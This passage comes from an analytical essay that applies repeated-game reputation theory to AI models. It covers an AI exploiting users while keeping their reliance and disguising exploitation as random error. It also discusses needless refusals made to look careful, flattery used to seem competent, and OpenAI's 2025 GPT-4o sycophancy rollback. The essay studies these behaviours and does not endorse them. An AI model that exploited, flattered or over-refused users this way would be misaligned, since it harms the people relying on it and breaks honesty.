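and she gets 3p on average. Lowering p helps the AI as long as users still rely, so it wants p just above one half. At exactly one half a user is indifferent, and if she guards, the AI earns only 0.5. There is therefore no single best commitment, only a limit of 2.5 that the AI can approach.

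| Probability of service | AI's payoff | User's payoff if she relies | User's payoff if she guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

When the AI goes from always serving the user to serving her about half the time, its payoff rises by about 0.5 and hers falls by about 1.5. If it serves her with probability 0.51, she knows it will exploit her almost half the time, but relying on it is still her best response, though barely better than guarding.

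The figure of one half depends on the chosen payoffs. If a user who relied on an exploiting AI got −8 instead of 0, she would rely on it only if the chance of service was above 90%. The best mixed commitment would then earn the AI about 2.1. The more exploitation hurts users, the less of it an AI can get away with, provided that users know how much it hurts.

A mixed commitment is harder to prove than a fixed one, because a user who learns that the AI served someone cannot see the probability with which it chose to do so. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the 1989 theorem to long-run players whose strategies can be observed only through noisy outcomes. If those outcomes are enough to identify the strategy in the long run, then for almost all payoffs, the lower and upper bounds on what a very patient player earns both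 converge to the most it could get by publicly committing to any strategy, mixed ones included. In the assistant game that amount is 2.5, so the AI cannot average close to 3 by exploiting users who keep relying on it, however patient it is.

The lower bound again holds only if the prior includes the right type. If users think the AI might be a type that serves two thirds of the time, a patient enough AI is guaranteed a payoff of about 2.33. To guarantee it nearly 2.5, Mailath and Samuelson let the prior include mixed types arbitrarily close to every possible mixture.

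They also show how much more patience this takes. Their proof measures users' prediction errors by relative entropy, the average log of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and the probability users gave it. The expected total over all rounds cannot exceed −log μ₀, where μ₀ is the prior probability of the type the AI imitates. For a prior of 1%, this limit is 4.6. If the AI always serves, each round in which a user guards adds at least 0.69 to the total, so users can again guard in at most six rounds. If the AI serves two thirds of the time, such a round may add as little as 0.057, so users may guard in as many as 81 rounds on average. If it serves 51% of the time, the limit rises to about 23,000 rounds.

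At δ = 0.99, the formula gives the AI a guaranteed payoff of only about 0.7 for imitating the type that serves two thirds of the time, compared with 1.88 for always serving. At δ = 0.999, the guarantee for imitating that type rises to about 2.17, and it becomes the better reputation.

These figures assume one observation per round. An AI might instead have a million conversations a month and decide independently in each one whether to serve the user. If the public record gave the share of users served, one month of data would easily distinguish a rate of 51% from 50%. By this reasoning, scale makes a mixed reputation easier to build, but only if the record contains the overall rate and not just a few stories about good and bad treatment.

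Whether users allow for mixed types is less clear. Pei calls the plausibility of such types "somewhat questionable", because it is hard to name reasonable payoffs that would lead anyone to randomise this way forever. In his own model, sellers differ only in their cost of high effort. If buyers consider at least two costs possible, no seller randomises after every history in the equilibria that are best for the seller. But any seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest still ends up with the same proportion of high to low effort as in the best mixed commitment.

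Language models may be a more natural example of a mixed type than human sellers. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so even with fixed weights it can treat two people differently in identical circumstances. Users also expect some mistakes. A developer could therefore disguise some exploitation as ordinary error, and users accustomed to the error rate would keep relying on the model. This is an inference from how the models work, and no measurement so far shows a developer doing it.

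### Little service without a mixed type

Even if users consider only the type that always serves, they may see much less service than the Stackelberg action suggests. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) studied how often a patient player takes its Stackelberg action in equilibrium. The highest possible frequency is 1, and the lowest is the minimum that gives the long-run player at least its Stackelberg payoff while the short-run players choose best responses.

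In the assistant game, the solution combines two kinds of round. In the first, users rely and the AI serves half the time, which earns it 2.5 on average. In the second, the AI exploits and users guard, which earns it 1. To average 2 overall, the AI needs the first kind in two thirds of rounds, so it serves in only one third of all rounds. Users average 1.5 when they rely and 1 when they guard, or about 1.33 overall, compared with 3 if the AI always served.

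Li and Pei prove that equilibria exist arbitrarily close to this minimum if the AI is patient enough. In these equilibria, the AI earns about 2, the same as it would by serving everyone, so an observer could not tell from its profits which kind of equilibrium its users were in.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

An AI could also build a reputation for telling users in advance what it will do. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a firm that each period learns its costs and announces an action before the customer decides. The firm may be honest or opportunistic. An honest firm keeps its word whenever it can, but chooses its announcements in its own interest. The customer sees the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in earlier periods.

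Trust grows here much as in the 1989 proof. A customer who ignores a promise must think there is a substantial chance that the firm will break it, so keeping the promise raises the firm's reputation. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, a patient firm of either type earns at least about as much as it could by committing to the best action for each set of circumstances.

The result depends on some uncertainty about what the firm can do. If it can always choose any action, there may be an equilibrium in which customers treat every promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist, so honest firms never make one. Occasional illness or inspections remove this equilibrium, because an honest firm that can supply only high quality has to promise it. When the firm makes a promise, it must also know with high probability what it will be able to do, or it will break too many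 promises it meant to keep.

An earlier version of *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives an example in which honesty earns a firm more than always supplying high quality, but leaves its customers worse off. A customer gets 2 from buying high quality, −2 from buying low quality, and 0 from not buying. Selling high quality earns the firm 1 in periods when it is cheap to produce and −1 when it is expensive, while selling low quality always earns 2. Three quarters of periods are cheap. If the firm cannot make announcements, there is an equilibrium in which it always supplies high quality, earning 0.5 on average and giving each customer 2. If it can, an honest firm would announce high quality in cheap periods and low quality in expensive ones, and customers would buy only in the cheap ones. The firm would then average 0.75 and its customers 1.5.

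Honesty therefore protects people against surprises, but it does not guarantee them good terms. In the demand game, an honest AI would announce that it will demand 7 and then demand it, and users who believed it would ask for 3. The airline's AI could truthfully warn passengers that it contests every claim.

In the assistant game, honesty helps users more. If the AI can announce only a single action, its best announcement is that it will serve. A user who believes this relies on the AI and gets 3 if it keeps its word. Serving only half of the users would break the promise to the other half. But an AI that can announce odds can honestly go back to serving 51% of the time. A notice that "some recommendations are sponsored" comes close to this, because it is true but each user must decide whether to rely without knowing whether her own recommendation is sponsored.

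Honesty about actions is also of little use if users cannot tell what an action means for them. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which high effort helps the customer in one state of the world and low effort in the other, and only the firm knows the state. In one equilibrium, the firm announces low effort whenever it can and always keeps its word. Customers still never buy, because they cannot tell whether low effort is what they need. Similarly, an AI might keep a promise to recommend the fund with the lowest fees when only the AI can tell whether that fund suits the user.

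### When reputation favours users

The four games suggest that reputation protects users only as far as their willingness to rely on the AI depends on being treated well, and that what they can get without relying on it limits how badly it can treat them.

In the assistant game, an AI that treats people badly loses the reliance it wants. In the chain store and demand games, the AI wants others to stay away or ask for little, and it achieves this by treating them harshly. Developers are in the first situation when they want people to use a product, but they may be in the second when people want to cancel a subscription, dispute a charge or ask for compensation.

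What users can get elsewhere matters even if they never leave. Suppose that users in the demand game can get 4 from a rival service. An AI that insists on 7 now loses them, because it leaves them only 3. Its most profitable commitment becomes demanding 5, so users stay and get 5.

Li and Pei find that, in their version of the product-choice game, subsidizing the low-end product raises the frequency of high effort in the worst equilibrium, because customers then require a higher chance of high effort before they buy the high-end product. Suppose a free checking tool makes guarding worth 0.5 more to each user, so that she relies on the assistant only if the chance of service is above three quarters. By Li and Pei's formula, the lowest frequency of service rises from one third to three fifths, and users' average payoff at that minimum rises from about 1.33 to 2.1. Most of the gain comes from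 more frequent service, because users guard, and so benefit directly from the tool, in only a fifth of rounds.

The same kind of help can backfire when the reputation is for toughness. Li and Pei find that a small subsidy for competitors who enter makes the incumbent fight more, while a large one removes its reason to fight. With b = 1/2, a competitor stays out if the chance of a fight is above one half. A subsidy of 0.3 raises that threshold to 0.8, so the incumbent has to fight more often to keep the competitor out. With a subsidy above 0.5, entering is worthwhile even for a competitor that is sure to face a fight, so fighting no longer deters entry. By analogy, modest legal help for passengers might lead the airline's AI to contest more claims, and it would stop only if the help made filing worthwhile even when the claim was sure to be contested.

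### The case from ordinary markets

Ordinary service businesses give reason for more optimism. Restaurants, plumbers and accountants depend on repeat business and recommendations, and most find it pays to treat customers well. If AI services are like these businesses, the chain store and the demand game are the wrong models for most of what they do.

The textbook account of such markets supports this view. Rasmusen (2006) describes a game in which firms pay a cost to enter a market, set a price, and choose high or low quality, which consumers cannot observe at that point. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calls this account the Klein-Leffler model. Suppose that high quality costs c per sale, low quality costs nothing, and a firm that cheats loses all its customers from the next round on. A cheating firm earns the price p once, a discounted average of (1 − δ)p, while a reliable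 one earns p − c in every round. Reliability pays if

p ≥ c/δ.

If c is 10 and news reaches customers monthly, with δ at 0.98, a price of 10.20 is enough to keep the firm honest. If news takes a year and δ is 0.80, the price has to be 12.50. Customers therefore pay a premium for honesty, but it is small when news reaches them quickly. Competition limits how far firms can raise prices above these levels.

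This favourable result assumes that customers find out about low quality and can trace it to the firm, which is harder with financial or medical advice than with a meal. It also assumes that they can easily go elsewhere. Someone with years of records in one assistant may have a much worse alternative than a restaurant customer, who loses nothing by trying the place next door, and so may accept worse treatment before leaving. And in Rasmusen's game each firm chooses one quality for all its customers, so it cannot serve most of them well and cheat the few least likely to complain.

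## Can concern for reputation make a well-meaning AI behave worse?

In the chain store and demand games, reputation hurts the other side because the two sides want different things, but it can also do damage when they want exactly the same thing. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which an expert, usually described as a car mechanic, wants to look good, and this destroys everything the expert and the customers could have gained from each other.

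### The honest mechanic

A motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist decides whether to hire him, and if she does, he chooses the repair. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. Both gain u from the right repair and lose w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u, and both get 0 if she doesn't hire him. With u = 1 and w = 2, each of them gets:

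| | Car needs a tune-up | Car needs an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic does a tune-up | 1 | −2 |
| Mechanic replaces the engine | −2 | 1 |

If the motorist knows that the mechanic is honest, she hires him, he makes the right repair, and each earns 1. This is still an equilibrium when the game repeats, however patient the mechanic is.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest and replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs he made, but not which ones the cars needed. An honest mechanic who always makes the right repair replaces half the engines he sees. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest, while a single tune-up proves that he is honest.

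A motorist loses 0.5 on average by hiring a dishonest mechanic. If she expects an honest one to make the right repair, she hires as long as the chance of dishonesty is below two thirds. Seven engine replacements in a row raise that chance from 1% to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%, which is high enough that she won't hire. Only one honest mechanic in 256 would start with eight cars that all need new engines, so an honest mechanic seems unlikely to lose business this way.

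But consider an honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and whose eighth car also needs one. If he replaces it, he earns 1 now and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 now but proves his honesty. Assuming that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, he then earns 1 in every later round. He prefers the tune-up if

−2(1 − δ) + δ > 1 − δ,

which holds when δ is above 3/4. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the general cutoff as (u + w)/(2u + w).

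The eighth motorist can work out that an honest mechanic would give her a tune-up and a dishonest one would give her a new engine, whatever her car needed. Either way she loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away. His record then stops changing, so everyone after her stays away too. An honest mechanic who has replaced six engines therefore knows that one more will end his business. He would give the seventh motorist a tune-up whatever her car needed, so she doesn't hire him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so trade never starts, even though the first motorist is 99% sure that the mechanic wants what she wants.

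Making dishonesty rarer doesn't help. If its probability is one in a million, it takes 21 replacements to put motorists off, which adds steps to the argument but leaves the cutoff for δ at 3/4. In the 1989 theorem, a tiny chance of a good type guarantees a patient player a high payoff, whereas here the player's patience is the reason that a tiny chance of a bad type removes a high payoff it would otherwise have had.

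The general proof works by contradiction, without counting cars. Suppose there is some highest level of suspicion at which motorists still hire. They hire only if an honest mechanic would make the right repair at least two thirds of the time, so he must replace engines in at most five sixths of cases. Each replacement therefore raises the odds that he is dishonest by at least a fifth. Just below the highest level, one replacement would push suspicion past it and end his business, so a patient honest mechanic would do a tune-up instead. But then no motorist would hire him at that level, which contradicts the assumption. If motorists don't always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, some trade can survive, but Wolitzky reports that the honest mechanic's payoff still falls to 0 as δ approaches 1.

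Trying to stand out can also do good. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, which Wolitzky describes alongside the mechanic game, employers don't know how able a worker is, so she works harder to impress them, and they benefit from the extra effort. But the mechanic who is about to lose future customers can impress them only by giving the present customer the wrong repair.

### When the effect appears

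Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, extend the result to a broad class of games. Put in terms of an AI and its users, the main conditions are:

- Users can decline to take part, and if they do, later users learn nothing about how the AI would have treated them.
- Users take part only if they expect helpful conduct with at least some minimum probability.
- All the helpful conduct that could bring users in sometimes produces a bad signal, meaning an outcome that is more common when the AI is of a bad type.
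- The AI can make bad signals rarer, and every other signal more common, by being less helpful.
- Staying away is the worst thing that users can do to the AI.

If bad types are possible and committed good types are rare enough, a very patient AI's payoff is no higher than it would be if nobody used it.

Ely and colleagues show that the mechanic's problem persists even when later motorists learn whether the repaired cars ran, as long as this information is less than perfectly accurate. It may be imperfect because, for instance, an honest mechanic sometimes misdiagnoses a car.

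It can help more to prove good intentions in a way that doesn't hurt the customer. Suppose the mechanic can give the customer money with the repair, and a dishonest mechanic never does. If the gift is large enough that motorists would come even for a tune-up they might not need, an honest mechanic can use it to show he is honest, and trade survives, whereas a smaller gift has no effect.

The relative cost of honest and misleading conduct also matters. Ely and colleagues describe a stockbroker who prepares economic reports before clients decide whether to come. He may announce bad times when times are good, to avoid looking like a broker who always announces good times. The bad reputation result may apply if an honest report costs more to prepare than a convincing gloomy one, but it doesn't apply if the gloomy report costs more.

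The collapse also depends on customers who care only about their own cars. If a motorist hired a mechanic who was about to lose all his customers, he could prove his honesty, but she would bear the expected loss and later motorists would benefit. Ely and Välimäki find that such losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. A daily user of an assistant partly meets this condition, because what she learns from one doubtful answer can help her with the next question. But a lasting relationship does not always prevent the problem. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, study a client who keeps deciding whether to go on using an expert of unknown ability. They find that reputational incentives can still be "exceedingly strong" when the expert's only aim is to keep the client for as long as possible.

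Reputation theory may predict very little if users can leave for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) argues that economists can't make general predictions about payoffs without strong assumptions about how exit works, even when the long-run player has a reputation to build.

### Why committed honesty may not help

The 1989 theorem suggests a remedy: motorists should believe that the mechanic might be committed to making the right repair every time. Ely and colleagues find that this works if such mechanics are common enough. With u = 1 and w = 2, if the chance that the mechanic is committed to honesty is above one third, a motorist hires him regardless of what the other types would do. But when both committed types are rare, the remedy works only if the honest type is far more likely than the dishonest one, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer.

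A committed honest mechanic also replaces engines. Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that a mechanic is committed to honesty, a 1% chance that he is committed to dishonesty, and a 98% chance that he is an ordinary honest mechanic who has made the right repairs so far. After seven replacements in a row, the chance that he is committed to dishonesty is 56%, and the chance that he is committed to honesty has fallen to 0.4%. An ordinary mechanic still has the same reason to do an unneeded tune-up on the eighth car.

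The 1989 guarantee fails here, as in Pei's trust game, because the customer moves first, and if she stays away, nobody sees how the mechanic would have treated her. Wolitzky states a more general theorem that allows for this. In it, the short-run players may respond to any conduct they could not tell apart from the long-run player's actual conduct, and the long-run player is guaranteed only its worst payoff under such responses. For the mechanic that payoff is 0, because staying away is one such response.

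### When customers see only part of the past

The mechanic's problem can disappear if motorists see only his recent jobs. In the example with a 1% chance of dishonesty, it takes eight replacements in a row to put motorists off. If they can see only his last seven jobs, his record never changes anyone's decision, so he can make the right repair every time.

Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that the problem returns when motorists see a long but limited stretch of the past, because of an "echo" effect. A run of bad signals stops motorists from hiring, which leads later motorists not to hire either, so the damage can outlast the record that caused it. He finds that no length of memory gives motorists useful information without also tempting the mechanic into harmful repairs. Fading memory works better. If each motorist sees a random sample of past jobs,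 with older jobs less likely to appear, the record can be informative while long echoes stay unlikely. Sperisen suggests that review websites could work this way.

Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, shows that if memory fades faster than a fairly lax threshold, the long-run player acts as though only the present round mattered. This also holds in other reputation games where one action is best for the long-run player whatever the other side does. For the honest mechanic, this means making the right repair, but in the assistant game it means exploiting the user. So a review system that discards old reviews quickly enough to stop a well-meaning AI from worrying about appearances would also remove a selfish AI's incentive to behave well.

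### Refusals that look responsible

An assistant faces the mechanic's problem when the most helpful answer looks reckless out of context. Suppose users ask whether they can safely change the dose of a medicine. Some need a direct answer and others need to see a doctor, but the users can't tell which. A reckless assistant always answers directly. Other people see screenshots of the answers, but not the medical details that justified them. A direct answer is then like a new engine, and a referral is like a tune-up. An assistant that wants to look careful has a reason to refer everyone to a doctor, and users who expect this stop asking.

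This is an inference from the theory, and it fits in some respects better than others. Users can stop using the assistant, and unasked questions leave no transcript. A generic referral also takes less work than a careful answer. But the theorem predicts a total collapse only if all helpful conduct can look bad, and a screenshot of a translation or a spreadsheet formula alarms nobody. More plausibly, people will keep using the assistant but take certain kinds of question elsewhere. Good work on spreadsheets won't bring those questions back, because a reckless assistant could be just as good with spreadsheets.

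Developers may also face penalties worse than losing users, such as lawsuits. In theory, a severe enough penalty for needless caution could keep the assistant helpful, but penalties that fall mostly on harmful answers would make it refuse more.

Concern for reputation can also tempt an AI to comply when it should refuse. Screenshots of absurd refusals can spread, and if people mainly suspect that an assistant refuses everything, even a justified refusal looks bad.

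Stephen Morris's 2001 paper "Political Correctness", which Wolitzky summarises, describes a close parallel to hedging. An adviser who knows which of two actions is right advises a listener twice. A good adviser wants what the listener wants, while a biased one always wants the same action. If both types care much more about the second round than the first, the listener learns nothing from the first round's advice in the only equilibrium. If one recommendation made an adviser look better, both types would give it regardless of the facts. An assistant that lists the same considerations for and against, whatever it knows about the case, would be doing something similar.

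### Flattery and the update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update reached everyone the next day, a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

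OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

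The checks before release didn't stop the update. It scored well on test datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't give figures for how much each change contributed. Experts told Fortune (2025) that week that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and one view in the article was that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

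A modest change in how training weighs user ratings can make it favour flattery, even if nobody asks for flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.9 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings make up the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.92 to 0.88. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.84. The ranking reverses when the main signal's weight falls below two thirds.

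### Training incentives or a reputation motive?

The 2025 episode doesn't need a model that cares about its reputation. Training rewarded answers that users rated well, and the model produced more of them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it weighed what future users would think of it. (Training on ratings may also teach a model to single out users who are easy to sway, which is a separate problem.)

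Needless refusals can have an equally simple cause that involves no audience or later rounds. Suppose that training penalises a harmful answer 20 times as heavily as a refusal of a legitimate request. The model then does better by refusing whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, so it refuses some requests that are 95% likely to be innocent. OpenAI's description of its release process in 2025 suggests a similar imbalance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while the company judged usefulness through datasets, expert trials and user reactions. This doesn't show how often its models refused requests.

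The developer may still have a reputation motive. If it fears damaging screenshots, it may penalize harmful answers heavily, and the model then learns to refuse without any such fear of its own. In that case the developer is the long-run player, and the mechanic's story applies to it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update also looks more like the choice of a patient company than of one that follows each day's ratings, since trial users had liked the update. Concern for its reputation may have helped users here, though the company itself cites early usage, internal signals and user feedback.

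If an AI did care about its reputation, it could flatter people to look competent, whether or not they enjoyed it. Wolitzky describes a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which a financial adviser wants to look smart. Suppose that asset A is the better buy 80% of the time, that half of advisers are smart and always know which is better, and that the rest are right 60% of the time. If all advisers reported honestly, recommending A would raise the chance that an adviser is smart from 50% to 59%, and recommending B would lower it to 31%. An adviser who thinks B is better therefore has a reason to recommend A. Similarly, an assistant that contradicts a confident user may look less competent to her, even when it is right, until events show who was correct.

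The two explanations make different predictions. If training on ratings is the cause, flattery should appear wherever a conversation resembles those that earned high ratings, whether or not anyone else will see it. If a reputation motive is the cause, flattery and needless refusals should become rarer when the model has good reason to believe that nobody else will learn of its answer and that the user won't return. Flattery meant to make the model look competent should also become rarer when the facts will soon come out. An experimenter could vary these conditions while keeping the request the same. Finding a difference would not prove a reputation motive, because a model trained on human writing may have learned to speak more carefully in public without caring about its own reputation.

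The simulated expert markets described earlier come closest to the mechanic's situation. Reputation slightly improved the conduct of some language models in those markets, whereas it makes the mechanic behave worse.

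## What must users be able to see for reputation to work?

The 1989 theorem assumes that each new user knows exactly how the AI treated everyone before her. In practice, she may know its average rating, a few news stories and what her friends have told her. Economists call this imperfect public monitoring, where everyone sees a signal after each round that depends partly on what the AI did and partly on chance. For example, a user's review may not reflect whether the AI served her well or exploited her.

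### Learning from noisy signals

Suppose each round of the assistant game adds one signal, good or bad, to the public record. The signal is good with probability p = 0.7 after service and r = 0.3 after exploitation. (Earlier, p was the chance of service.)

Take the earlier case in which users see a 1% chance that the AI is committed to serving and expect a strategic AI to serve a fifth of the time. They expect a good signal from a committed AI with probability 70%, and from a strategic one with probability

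0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

A good signal then raises the AI's reputation from 1% to 1.8%, compared with nearly 5% when users can see the service itself. A bad signal lowers it to 0.5%, even if the AI served. An AI that serves gets more good signals than bad, so its reputation rises on average, to about 1.4%. But its reputation can still fall through bad luck, so the earlier proof, in which reputation never fell, no longer works.

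The 1992 extension of the theorem handled this with advanced probability theory. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) introduced a shorter method based on relative entropy, the measure of prediction error described earlier. Mailath and Samuelson set out the argument step by step.

Suppose the AI always serves. Before the first round, users' beliefs imply a probability for every possible sequence of signals. This is a weighted average of two probabilities, with 1% of the weight on the sequence's probability if the AI is committed and 99% on the probability users expect if it is strategic. The first is the true probability, because the AI is behaving like a committed one. So if a sequence of ten signals has a true probability of 2%, users give it at least 0.02%. However long the sequence, their estimate is too low by a factor of at most 100. The earlier limit on users'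 total error comes from the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6.

The expected error for a whole sequence is the sum of the expected errors for each signal in turn, so the limit also holds with noisy signals. A user who guards thinks the chance of service is at most one half, so she puts the chance of a good signal at 0.5 or less when it is really 0.7. Her error is at least

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082.

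Dividing 4.6 by 0.082 gives a limit of about 56 rounds, on average, in which users guard. With exact monitoring the limit was six.

### What reputation adds when signals are noisy

Noise also reduces what the AI can earn without a reputation. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, works with the same payoffs as the assistant game and gives the limit as

max(1, 2 − (1 − p)/(p − r)),

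which is 1.25 when p is 0.7 and r is 0.3.

To see why, suppose that users know the AI is strategic but rely on it anyway. The AI would gain 1 by exploiting one of them, and doing so would raise the chance of a bad signal from 30% to 70%. To deter exploitation, each bad signal must reduce the AI's later payoffs by at least 1/0.4, or 2.5, for example because users guard for a while. But 30% of signals are bad even when the AI serves, so it still loses an average of 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, per round, which lowers its average payoff from 2 to 1.25.

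The fraction in the formula can be written as 1/(L − 1), where L is the probability of a bad signal after exploitation divided by its probability after service. In this example L is 7/3. If L is 2 or less, the AI can earn only 1, the same as in a single encounter. Mailath and Samuelson report that when the two probabilities are two thirds and one third, which makes L exactly 2, the only equilibrium outcome is exploitation in every round.

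If the AI is patient enough, a small chance that it is committed raises its payoff towards 2. Users who have come to expect service attribute an occasional bad signal to chance and keep relying on the AI. The table compares the most the AI can earn without a reputation with the least it can earn with one, when users initially see a 1% chance that it is committed. It assumes one signal per round, equally accurate after service and exploitation, and an owner who values income a year from now at 80% of the same income today.

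| Accuracy of signals | Most the AI can earn without reputation | Rounds in which users may guard, on average | Guarantee with reputation, daily rounds | Guarantee, monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 13 | 1.98 | 1.54 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 24 | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 56 | 1.93 | none |
| 60% | 1.00 | 229 | 1.72 | none |

With daily rounds, the guarantee is higher than the limit without reputation in every row. It falls as signals get worse, but the limit without reputation falls faster, so the AI gains more from its reputation when signals are poor. Mailath and Samuelson make the same observation about their own example. With monthly rounds, the guarantee is below that limit in every row, so the theorem no longer shows that reputation helps. (It may still help, because the guarantee is only a lower bound.)

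A popular assistant would probably generate more than one signal a day. If it treats everyone the same way, a thousand independent ratings are enough to distinguish a 70% rate of good ratings from a 50% rate, so noise alone is a minor obstacle to building a reputation. A much bigger obstacle is ratings that don't depend on the conduct that matters.

### Conduct that leaves the same record

Suppose exploited users don't notice what happened to them, so they are just as likely as well-served users to leave a good rating. Users will then learn to predict the ratings perfectly but learn nothing from them about how the AI behaves.

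The general theorem that explained the mechanic's case also applies here, and it guarantees a patient AI roughly the payoff from whichever confirmed best response is worst for it. Wolitzky calls a user's action an ε-confirmed best response to the AI's conduct if it meets two conditions. First, the action must be a best response to some conduct, possibly different from the AI's actual conduct, that would change the probability of each signal by less than ε. Second, no other action may be sometimes better for the user and never worse.

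If ratings are the same after service and exploitation, guarding is a confirmed best response to service. An AI that serves users who guard gets 0, so the theorem guarantees it no more than 0 for always serving. It can get at least 1 by exploiting, and there is still a bleak equilibrium in which it always exploits and users always guard. Users who initially believe there is a 1% chance that the AI is committed still believe the chance is 1% after a million good ratings.

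A record can also reveal some kinds of exploitation and hide others. For example, rude or careless answers might bring the share of good ratings down to 30%, while steering users towards products that pay a commission leaves it at 70%. A long record at 70% would then show that an AI isn't careless, but it wouldn't rule out steering. A user who suspects steering is right to guard against it if she would lose enough by it.

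Averages have a similar weakness. Suppose full effort earns good ratings 70% of the time, moderate effort 50% and exploitation 30%. If users see only an average of 50%, they cannot tell whether the AI makes a moderate effort for everyone or serves half of its users well and exploits the rest. Only full effort for everyone can produce an average of 70%, so an AI that always makes full effort can prove it with the average alone.

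### When users misread the signals

Users may also be wrong about how conduct relates to signals. Vong studies a case in which they are right about a strategic AI but expect slightly too much of a committed one. For instance, they might imagine that commitment involves exceptional care and expect a committed AI to get good signals 71% of the time, when no conduct produces more than 70%. To these users, a long record of service therefore looks more like that of a strategic AI choosing to serve than that of a committed one.

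Vong's main theorem is that even a vanishingly small misreading of this kind removes the whole gain from reputation. He lets the AI become extremely patient, then lets the error shrink to zero, and finds that the AI's payoff is at most 1.25 in every equilibrium. The error can be about something other than quality. In another of his examples, customers expect a committed firm to have slightly more missing or inconclusive reviews than it really would.

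A small misreading damages reputation slowly. If the expected rate is 71% and users also expect a strategic AI to serve, the odds they give that an always-serving AI is committed fall by about 0.024% per round. Those odds take about 9,500 rounds to fall to a tenth of their starting value, or 26 years with one signal a day. If users expect 80%, the same fall takes about 82 rounds.

There is also reason to doubt the theorem, at least as stated in the first version of the paper. Gossner's argument still works when users misjudge the committed AI, except that their total error can now grow slightly each round. If users expect a rate of 71%, it can grow by 0.00024 per round, the relative entropy between the true and expected signals. Each round in which a user guards still adds at least 0.082 to the total. Over a long game, users can therefore guard in at most about 0.3% of rounds, and a very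 patient AI that always serves earns at least 1.99. It can do this in any equilibrium, so 1.25 cannot be the most it earns. The AI's reputation wears away only while users expect service anyway, and it recovers once they stop expecting it, because each good signal then surprises them.

The proof's weak point seems to be its third step, where Vong argues that if users' responses are almost optimal against a strategic AI, the AI can't get a higher payoff than it could without a reputation. But an ordinary reputation that starts from a prior of one in a million meets that condition and still guarantees a patient enough AI a payoff of nearly 2.

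If this objection is right, the damage depends on the size of the misreading. When users expect 80% from a committed AI, the guarantee falls to about 1.3, and at 85% it is too low to be useful. In the extreme case, a user thinks a trustworthy assistant never makes mistakes, so one bad signal convinces her that this assistant is not trustworthy, even if it has served everyone. Developers who advertise near-perfect reliability may therefore make it harder for their products to earn trust, though this is an inference from the model that no study of users has tested.

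Vong also proves a positive result that does not depend on the doubtful step. The gain from reputation survives if users think a committed AI might produce signals at a rate the real AI can match. This condition always holds if users give some probability, however small, to the true relationship between conduct and signals. It can also hold when they are wrong about that relationship. For example, if they expect a committed AI to get only 65% good signals, a strategic AI can match that rate by serving seven eighths of the time. Users still rely on it, and it earns about 2.13, slightly more than it would by always serving.

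### When users don't know what a good signal means

Reputation can fail even when users include the truth among the possibilities they consider. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) starts with the example of environmental labels on products. Some labels reflect strict standards and others are fake, so a shopper who sees one doesn't know how much she can learn from it about the firm. In the paper's model, the firm knows how its conduct produces the signals consumers see, but consumers have to work it out.

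The assistant game can be adapted to show the problem. Suppose raters are either discerning or easily flattered, each with a prior probability of one half. If they are discerning, 70% of ratings are good after service and 30% after exploitation. If they are easily flattered, these figures are reversed. The AI knows which kind of raters it has, but new users don't. As before, there is a 1% chance that the AI always serves.

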